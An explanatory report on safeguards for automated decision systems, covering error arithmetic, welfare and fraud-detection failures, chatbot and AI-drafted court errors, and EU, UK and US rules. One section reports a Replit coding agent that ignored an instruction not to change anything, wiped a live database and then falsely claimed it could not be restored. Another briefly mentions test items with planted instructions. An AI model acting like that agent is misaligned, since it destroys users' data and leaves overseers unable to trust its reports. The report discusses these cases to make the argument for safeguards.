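# Safeguards for automated decision systems, from classifiers to generative models and agents

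## Automated decisions and how many outputs a system can produce

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision or produces an output that largely determines one. Card issuers use such systems to approve payments, mail services to hide spam, employers to screen job applications and governments to check benefit claims. These systems need not use artificial intelligence, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers everything from hand-written rules to generative AI, models that produce text, images, audio or video instead of choosing from a fixed list of outputs.

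Automated decision systems make mistakes, and a safeguard is anything that prevents a mistake, catches it before it does harm, or reveals it afterwards. How much safeguarding a system needs depends mainly on how much harm its mistakes could do. A misfiled newsletter wastes a few seconds, but a wrongly stopped benefit can leave someone unable to pay the rent. Which safeguards will work depends largely on the size of the system's *output space*, the set of all outputs it could produce. A spam filter has two possible outputs, while a model that writes letters has far more than anyone could read, so much of what engineers know about testing the filter does not apply to the model.

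### The output and the decision

A model outputs information, such as a label, a number or a paragraph, and the decision is what happens to somebody because of that output. Suppose a fraud model gives a benefits claim a score of 0.8 out of 1. One office responds by asking the claimant for a payslip, and another stops the payment. Both use the same model, with the same error rate, but a wrong score does far more damage at the office that stops the payment. For this reason, *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) ties a system's operational risk to the predicted label and the action policy together.

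A model's output can become a decision without any change to the model. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) sort AI outputs into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. On this account, a recommendation about whom to hire becomes a decision once software applies it automatically.

Staff who can overrule a program can still end up accepting nearly all its results. From 2014, Poland's job centres used a scoring program that put each unemployed person in one of three groups, which determined what help the person could apply for. Clerks had the final say, but early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they overrode the program in just under 1 in 100 cases. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to score a woman's risk of further domestic violence, and the score helps determine her protection.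 Officers may overrule it, but they accepted its scores about 95% of the time, according to a New York Times investigation described in The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

Careful officers would also accept a score that was nearly always right, so a high acceptance rate does not prove deference. The Polish evidence is stronger because it includes reasons for deferring. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. When staff always follow a score, the score is in practice the decision. The EDPS takes the same view of any process in which the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

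### Types of system, from a fixed rule to an agent

A *fixed rule* is a condition that a person writes and software applies, as when a benefits program rejects every claimant whose savings exceed a limit. The other types usually learn from data. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes two ways of doing this. A model can copy people's past judgments, as essay-grading software copies teachers' marks, or predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. The predicted outcome is often only a stand-in for what the organisation wants. For example, police who want to reduce crime may predict arrests instead, because arrests are what they have on record.

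A *binary classifier* gives each input one of two labels. A spam filter learns from e-mails that people have marked as spam or not spam, then sorts new ones. It usually computes a score for each e-mail and compares it with a cut-off, called a threshold, to determine the label. A *multi-class classifier* gives each input one of three or more labels. A bank's help desk might use one to send each customer's message to one of 20 queues.

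A *risk score* shows users the number the model produces. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a system in Wisconsin's public schools that gives educators an estimated probability of on-time graduation for every pupil in grades 6 to 9, along with a label of low, moderate or high risk. Such probabilities are easy to interpret if they match how often events occur (calibration). *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) explains that about one out of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 1% should then experience the event.

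A *ranking* puts items in order. If a recruiter uses software to rank 20 applicants and interviews only the top five, the ranking determines who gets an interview, even though the software rejected nobody.

A *text generator* composes its answer from tokens, which are chunks of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model has a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each of them. Software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. In everyday terms, the decision might be a shop's chatbot telling a customer that she cannot return a coat, or a summary of a claimant's file that an officer reads instead of the file. The European Commission observes that one can technically regard generated content as a sequence of predictions or decisions. Seen that way,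 a text generator is a classifier with 100,000 possible outputs, and it runs several hundred times per answer, with each run depending on all the earlier ones.

A *multimodal generator* works with more than one medium. For example, an insurer can submit photographs of a dented car and get back a written repair estimate, with the damage outlined on the photographs.

An *AI agent* is a generative model that takes actions through software tools, often many in a row. Each action it requests is a *tool call*. A shop's agent might look up an order, check the delivery date and refund the customer. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) split such a refund into three events. The output is the language model's text, "process the refund". The decision comes when a planning component adopts that text as its next step. The action comes when a tool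 runs with credentials that can move money. In their view, each event needs its own control, and a system that passes the model's text straight to the tool as a command has no governance.

### Counting the outputs

| System | Calculation | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier | two labels | 2 |
| Multi-class classifier, 20 labels | one label from the list | 20 |
| Risk score in whole percentages | 0 to 100 | 101 |
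| Ranking of 20 items | 20! = 20 × 19 × … × 1 | about 2.4 × 10^18 |
| Text of 500 tokens, vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000^500 | about 10^2500 |
| Image of 512 by 512 pixels, 24-bit colour | (2^24)^262,144 | about 10^(1.9 million) |

A computer that checked a billion orderings a second would need 77 years to check every ranking of 20 items. Possible texts far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80), so a similar comparison would not help for text. The image figure comes from 262,144 pixels, each of which can take any of 2^24 (about 16.8 million) colours.

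Most of those token strings are gibberish that a trained model would almost never produce, so the raw count overstates how many outputs are likely. But even if only ten tokens were plausible at each step, 10^500 texts would remain, which is still far too many to test exhaustively.

An agent has no fixed number of possible outputs. If it can choose among 50 tool calls at each of 20 steps, it can produce 50^20 sequences, or about 10^34, not counting the free text it can put into each call. Its actions also change the files and accounts that the next step starts from.

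### What a larger output space takes away

A binary classifier can make only two kinds of error. A classifier with 20 labels can make 20 × 19 = 380 kinds, which is still few enough to list in a spreadsheet. Nobody can list every possible error in a letter that a system writes to a claimant. The letter might cite a repealed rule, give the wrong deadline, reveal someone else's address, or get every fact right but frighten the claimant out of appealing with its tone.

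When a system can produce too many outputs to list, a single error rate is much less meaningful. A generated letter with eleven correct sentences and one false one is only partly right, and the harm depends on which sentence is false. Hundreds of differently worded letters could all be acceptable, so testers can't check each one against a single correct answer and need a person or another model to judge it.

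Text generators also lack a threshold that works like a spam filter's. Raising a spam filter's threshold makes it hide fewer legitimate e-mails but let through more spam, and this trade-off can be plotted. A text generator assigns a probability to each token, but a low probability may reflect an unusual phrase rather than a false statement.

In *Consequential decision making and general-purpose AI*, a set of slides for Colorado legislators, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian describes much the same loss. Older systems had one task, such as predicting whether a child would be in foster care two years after a first report. Evaluators could check the prediction against what happened, knew what kind of inputs to expect and could repeat the test. He argues that general-purpose AI tools cannot be evaluated in these ways. Taken literally, that is too strong, because an organisation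 can fix the task and the inputs and then measure the results, as he himself requires before such tools are used for consequential decisions.

### Generators that may answer only yes or no

One way to narrow a generative model's task is to let it answer only yes or no, or pick from a short list. It then has the same kind of output space as a classifier, so its errors can be counted. In *Decision Models*, Zhang and Qi (2026) tested eleven configurations of language models restricted this way on 1,000 cases of routing, document checking, rule application and similar work. The best, a GPT model at medium reasoning effort, got 97.1% right. Ten of the eleven returned a permitted answer every time. The exception, Qwen3.5 in its reasoning mode, gave 11 unusable responses because it hit its length limit or broke off early, which ordinary classifiers don't do.

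A permitted answer can also be wrong for reasons specific to generative models. Restricting a model's output does not restrict its input, which is still free text. Zhang and Qi's test included 35 items in both an original and a tampered version, with altered characters or a planted instruction. Ten configurations answered all 35 originals correctly, but scores on the tampered versions ranged from 24 to 35. Both GPT configurations answered every tampered item correctly, so the weakness is not inevitable. But 35 items is a small sample, and a model that failed 8% of the time would still get them all right about once in twenty tries.

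Models can also mishandle changes in wording. Putting "Is it false that" in front of a yes/no question should reverse the answer. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026), it left the probability from one model, LAYA-TD, almost unchanged, so accuracy fell from 64% to 36%. Telling the model to pay attention to the question's polarity did not help. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), an audit of 23 models, found that some reversed their advice on early withdrawals from retirement savings 80% of the time between two logically equivalent wordings.

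Forcing models to choose from fixed answers accounts for part of such swings. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), small models' answers shifted by up to 76 percentage points when a proposal changed from "should" to "should not", but people who coded a sample of the responses found that the instability was real but smaller than the agree/disagree answers suggested. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a "yes" reflects the verdict, the word itself and its place in the list of options. A changed answer does not show which of these caused the change.

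Stronger models seem more consistent, at least when a question is only paraphrased. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three frontier models departed from their usual clinical decision in under 9% of trials after a paraphrase. That rate was not statistically different from the 3% when the researchers repeated the identical question. This does not contradict the other results, because paraphrase is a milder test than negation.

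### The four outcomes of a yes/no check

When a system has two possible outputs and each case has two possible correct answers, there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims, 1% of them fraudulent, and its classifier flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
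| Honest | 4,950 (false positives) | 94,050 (true negatives) | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly flags, here 4,950 out of 99,000, or 5%. The *false negative rate* is the share of harmful cases that it lets through, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. An investigator who opens a flagged file most needs to know the chance that the claim is fraudulent, which neither rate gives. Of the 5,850 flagged claims, 900 are fraudulent, or about 15%, and the other 85% or so come from honest claimants.

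The reason is the *base rate*, how common fraud is among all claims. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so 5% of the honest group is a bigger crowd than 90% of the fraudulent group. In general:

share of flags that are right = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate, d the share of frauds caught and f the false positive rate. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, two out of three of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Overall accuracy does not show how many flags are correct. When 1% of claims are fraudulent, the classifier sorts 94.95% of all claims correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would score 99%.

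### Five kinds of safeguard

If a system gives a score, an organisation can move the threshold and refer doubtful cases to a person. If a model generates text or images, the organisation can restrict what it may produce and add an *output filter*, a separate check that blocks or alters an output before anyone uses it. Many filters are yes/no classifiers, so the base-rate arithmetic applies to them too. For an agent, the organisation can add *permission checks*, which test each tool call before it runs, because actions such as refunds are harder to reverse than text. *Human review* gives a person the power to change or stop an output or action before it takes effect, but it does little good if that person rarely overrules the system, as happened with the Polish clerks. After launch, *monitoring* looks for errors that testing missed and for changes in the incoming cases that make the old test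 results out of date.

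## What has gone wrong, from simple rules to generative models

Simple automated systems need safeguards too. Two of the largest documented failures of automated decisions came from fixed rules that a clerk could have applied with a calculator.

### Fixed rules that produced false debts

In 2015 the Australian government began checking past welfare payments against tax records, in a scheme now known as Robodebt. A recipient's benefit depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. When the tax and welfare records didn't match and nobody explained the difference, the welfare department could spread the year's income evenly over all the fortnights. It then recalculated the benefit and demanded repayment of the supposed overpayment.

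A hypothetical student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other 13. She correctly reports no income while on the benefit, so she owes nothing. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150, averaging produces a false overpayment of (500 − 150) × 0.5 = A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 over the 13 fortnights on the benefit. An expert who reported to the official inquiry explained on Austaxpolicy, a tax-policy site, that averaging assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students.

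Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme traced the scheme from a pilot in April 2015 to November 2019, when the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income. The commission found that averaging, as the department used it, did not give accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income.

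The Robodebt scheme lacked a check of its rule against the law and real pay records before anyone applied it. Having a clerk decide each case would not have been enough, because a clerk who applies the same formula gets the same false debt. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that one version of the scheme was even called the PAYG Manual Intervention Process.

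Appeals helped individuals but did not stop the scheme. Tribunal members struck down the use of averaging in many cases, but the department kept using it, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency alert senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal questions, and that it generally not collect a debt while someone disputes it. It also recommended that departments open their business rules to independent experts.

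The government later reduced the averaged debts to zero, but that could not undo all the harm. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. A court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who choose an individual assessment can expect payments to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after averaging stopped.

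Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with wages, and its software went further by accusing people of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) made such findings without human involvement from October 2013 to August 2015. It was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", in the words of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), which described how it worked:

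1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what a claimant had reported. If they differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. If no answer came within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also said that the mistake was unintentional.
3. It issued notices demanding repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
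4. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state could take tax refunds and then part of the person's wages.

MiDAS could not assess intent, which separates fraud from an honest mistake. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, did not answer a questionnaire that the agency posted to her online account about a year after her benefits ended. The agency demanded that she repay US$7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of US$28,380. Cahoo admitted deleting e-mail alerts from the agency, but someone no longer claiming benefits might do that, so failing to answer was poor evidence of fraud.

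The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a partial review by the state, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). A separate state audit, published in February 2016, measured the results of appeals. Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, as FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the appeal results overstate the error rate among all findings.

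The fullest count comes from Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Reviewers went through 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed:

| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

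Together these rates imply about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the penalties. In most of these cases the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, so the debt could be genuine even though the accusation and the penalty were wrong.

The lower reversal rate in cases with an investigator suggests that human review helped. It does not prove this, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and staff who made fraud findings could use the same decision rules as the software. In an interim count of cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of reversals to averaging wages over a whole quarter. Investigators had not corrected this error, which was essentially the same as Robodebt's.

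The district court found that a consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have the software only propose decisions, which an examiner would then review. But an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would have been easier than objecting.

A timely appeal did not always protect a claimant's money. Grant Bauserman contested a demand for US$19,910 within the deadline, but the state still took his tax refund in June 2015. The agency declared its findings void that September and returned the money (Michigan Supreme Court, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2022). The State of Michigan (2022) announced a US$20 million settlement of the case. Because of an earlier ruling on time limits, the settlement excluded anyone whose money the state had first taken before 9 March 2015.

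### Risk scores and automatic deactivation

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than their mistakes justified. From 2013, one of its tools was a risk model that scored applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used whether an applicant was Dutch as a risk factor, and that officials did not learn why an application had scored highly. They therefore had little basis for disagreeing with the score.

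The score triggered an investigation, but policy determined how much harm followed. The tax authority often reclaimed a whole year's benefit when a parent could not document a small part of the childcare costs, and the highest administrative court accepted this practice until 2019. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned in January 2021.

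The tax authority had also investigated whole childcare agencies and their customers together, without relying on the model to pick each family, so a better model would have spared only some parents. The missing safeguards included a test for discrimination before launch, reasons that the reviewing official could check, and a limit that kept repayment in proportion to a parent's mistake.

Uber's case shows what can happen when software acts directly on a threshold. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a €824,990,000 fine against the company for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. According to the authority's statement, quoted in *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026), the software tracked driving behaviour and customer reviews. It temporarily deactivated accounts if it detected suspected fraud or ratings that were too low,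 and permanently deactivated them if ratings were persistently low.

The suspected frauds included taking needless detours to raise fares and accepting trips without intending to complete them, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Software can measure a detour, but a driver may take the same detour to avoid a closed road or to overcharge, and a person could have asked the driver about it before Uber suspended the account.

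The authority found two violations of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Uber had made decisions with serious effects on drivers without any human assessment, which Article 22 generally forbids, and had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. A deactivated driver immediately lost all income from the platform. The investigation began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. The Dutch authority led it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French privacy regulator CNIL, describes how the two authorities worked together.

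Uber has appealed the decision. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. But according to DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026), Uber said it no longer deactivated accounts permanently by automated means alone, which would suggest that it once did. The authority says the violations have stopped, so the appeal concerns what happened before 2023.

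The number of drivers affected is also unclear. Uber says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, and cites this to argue that the fine is disproportionate. But that figure covers one year out of five and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. The authority has published no total, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The same article puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. The amount reflects the company's size, so it doesn't indicate how many drivers lost work.

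### Generated text in a fare dispute and two court rulings

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for a trip after his grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused his claim for the discount.

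In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told him. The tribunal held that the company was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page over another. The missing safeguard was a check that the chatbot's answers matched the airline's policy.

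The ruling does not establish that the chatbot used generative AI, although people often cite the case as a failure of that technology. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT's release made generative models common in customer service. An outdated prewritten answer could have misled him just as well.

There is no such doubt about two US court rulings from the summer of 2025. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case and attributed words to the law that were not in it. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a shareholder lawsuit contained invented quotations from earlier cases. Both judges withdrew their rulings after lawyers pointed out the errors.

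The judges explained the errors in letters that Senator Charles Grassley published in October 2025. A law clerk in Wingate's office had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review, in which staff check every citation. Wingate's corrected order still blocked the law, so a check of the outcome alone would have missed the mistakes in the order's reasoning.

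### An agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran commands that wiped the application's live database. By Lemkin's account, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then produced a false statement that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked.

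Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a public post and said it was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He said the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its restore function and adding a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Lemkin's instruction had been only text in the model's input, and nothing in the software enforced it. A permission check would have blocked the command whatever text the model produced.

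### How the cases compare

| Case | People affected | Duration | Could the operator undo it? | Notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | about 433,000 | 2015–2019 | debts yes, distress and deaths no | debt notices | won individual cases, did not stop the scheme |
| MiDAS | 49,910 in the state's review | 2013–2015 | refunds, often years later | online or by post, often missed | 30 days; the state could still seize money |
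| Dutch childcare benefits | tens of thousands of parents | much of the 2010s | only partly, through compensation | no reason for selection | courts backed full repayment until 2019 |
| Uber | no published total | 2018–2022 | accounts yes, lost working time no | inadequate, the regulator found | Uber says drivers could dispute suspensions |
| Air Canada | one known customer | one booking | yes, with money | correct policy on another page | succeeded after 15 months |
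| US court rulings | parties to two cases | days to weeks | yes, by replacing the text | full text available to the parties | lawyers' objections worked quickly |
| Replit agent | one customer | one session | yes, from a restore point | customer saw the damage | direct complaint to the company |

The harm in these cases does not increase with the complexity of the system. The two fixed rules did far more damage than the chatbot or the agent, because governments applied them to many people and could take money before anyone examined the evidence. The agent deleted a whole database within one session, but a restore point limited the loss.

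Whether people could discover and challenge an error also depended on who they were. The parties in the court cases had lawyers, who could read the faulty reasoning in full and knew whom to tell. Many of the people whom MiDAS accused had stopped claiming benefits or moved house, and some learned of the accusation only after the deadline for appeal. A right to appeal is a weak safeguard if the person does not hear of the decision in time, or if the organisation collects the money anyway.

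A system's complexity affects how an organisation finds and fixes its faults. A fixed rule makes the same mistake for everyone in the same position, so a few successful appeals can expose a flaw in thousands of cases if somebody looks for the pattern. Correcting the rule then fixes the mistake for everyone. But finding an invented quotation in one generated ruling does not show where the next will appear, so someone has to check each document.

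### What a few known failures cannot show

These cases show that simple systems can do serious harm, but not how often they do. Estimating a failure rate would require knowing how many comparable systems exist, including those that work, and how many decisions they make. The cases also became known because people sued, complained or had a public platform. If a system wrongly turns away job applicants, the errors may go unnoticed because the applicants see only a rejection. Some faults emerge only when outsiders measure a system's performance, as happened with a widely used sepsis alarm from the hospital software company Epic.

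The comparison also does not prove that fixed rules are more dangerous than generative models. Governments have used rules for decades to handle payments to millions of people, while agents with comparable powers are recent. An agent with the power to stop benefits could put just as many people at risk.

The cases also don't establish whether people would have decided better. Michigan's figures show why this is hard to settle. In the year to September 2016, after trained staff had taken over fraud decisions, judges still reversed or modified 41% of the agency decisions they reviewed. That figure covers only appealed cases, and it includes disputes unrelated to fraud and possibly some older automated decisions. A fair comparison would have staff and software decide the same claims, then check both sets of decisions against the same evidence.

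## How laws, regulators and companies decide which systems need safeguards

Lawmakers have used three main tests to decide which automated systems need safeguards. EU and UK data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. The EU's AI Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. New laws in Colorado and California depend on how much a system's output influenced the decision. These tests often give different results for the same system, because a program can do harm without being AI, and can effectively determine a decision that a person formally makes.

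### Serious decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them and protects the person's interests, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

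Article 22 applies in the same way whatever the type of software, from a hand-written income limit to a neural network. The Dutch authority applied it to Uber's automatic deactivations without having to show that Uber used AI.

A company can try to get around the article by having an employee click "confirm" on each refusal and arguing that software did not decide alone. Regulators say the employee's involvement must be meaningful, but that requirement does not settle cases where one company produces a score and another acts on it.

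In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a score that SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, sells to lenders to estimate how likely a person is to repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans.

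The court wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, which the bank could not give because it had not calculated the score. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information. The court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores clearly follows the score, but one that reads each file and refuses 70 is much harder to classify.

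In February 2026, the UK went from restricting most significant solely automated decisions to allowing them by default, when Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR. A British company may now leave a significant decision to software on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Restrictions like the old ones remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as such involvement.

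German and British law treat an online lender that automatically refuses applicants differently. In Germany, the lender must first establish that the contract requires automation, that a law allows it or that applicants agreed to it. In Britain, it can usually go ahead and offer a review afterwards. The British approach spares companies from having to justify automating decisions that nobody would contest, such as instant approvals. For refusals, it relies on people learning of the decision and objecting in time, which many people accused of fraud by MiDAS did not manage to do.

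### A list of sensitive uses

The AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their intended use. Its Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A system intended for a listed use is normally *high-risk*, however accurate it is. Its provider must then manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

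A list has a practical advantage over Article 22 because a company that builds software to rank job applicants can tell before writing any code that the rules apply. Under Article 22, the SCHUFA test depends on what customers later do with the score.

Lists also cover some harmless systems, so Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system that poses no significant risk and does only one of four limited jobs. It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for departures from past decisions without replacing a person's judgment, or prepare material for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate their characteristics or behaviour, cannot be exempt. Software that converts CVs to a common format could therefore be exempt, but software that ranks candidates could not.

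The provider judges whether its system qualifies for the exemption. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, still requires a provider that claims the exemption to document its assessment and to register the system in an EU database, though the entry can be less detailed than before. Outsiders can see that a provider has claimed the exemption, but a national authority has to request the assessment to check whether the claim is sound.

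The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause, since it postponed only part of the Act.

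The Act has a larger gap for simple systems. Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to reclaim benefits, and Robodebt was used to reclaim benefits. But the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so an averaging formula like Robodebt's would not count as AI.

### Influence on the decision

Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

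Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the new test is whether software "materially influences" a consequential decision. To meet it, the software's output must both be more than a trivial factor in the decision and affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits.

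Colorado's law covers more than Article 22 does. If a bank's software recommends refusing a loan and an officer studies the file for half an hour before agreeing, Article 22 does not apply because the software did not decide alone, but Colorado's law probably still does. The law also covers hand-written rules, because it defines the technology as anything that processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output that helps someone make a decision about a person. It exempts calculators, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning.

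The duties are lighter than the AI Act's. An organisation must give notice that it uses such a system, but a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The person can correct wrong facts, though not opinions, predictions or scores, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the violation.

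Several of the law's exclusions have little to do with how much harm a mistake could do. The law does not treat activities relating to fraud-prevention technology as consequential decisions, so it may not cover a system like MiDAS, even though a false accusation of fraud can seriously harm a claimant. Most of its rules also do not apply to health-care organisations that federal privacy law covers, except when they make employment decisions.

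The law also exempts tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A generated summary can still steer a decision through what it omits, though the exemption seems to assume that summaries, unlike scores, only inform decisions. If a model summarises a 60-page claim file in ten lines and omits the doctor's letter, an officer who reads only the summary will probably refuse the claim, even without a score or recommendation. Omissions are also harder to audit than scores, because an auditor can compare scores with results but has to read the file to find an omission.

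California's new law, SB 947 or the "No Robo Bosses Act", is narrower and stricter. It covers employers who discipline or dismiss people, and it became law on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027 (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), an employer may not discipline or dismiss anyone based on software alone. An employer that relies primarily on software must have a person corroborate the result, and may not use the result if that person cannot do so or finds it misleading. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied on software and whom to contact.

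If a warehouse's software flags a packer as too slow, a manager could look at her work, ask her supervisor and discover that her scanner was broken. But the law also lets a reviewer corroborate the result with the same data the software used, and a manager who did that would see the same low scan count and confirm the result.

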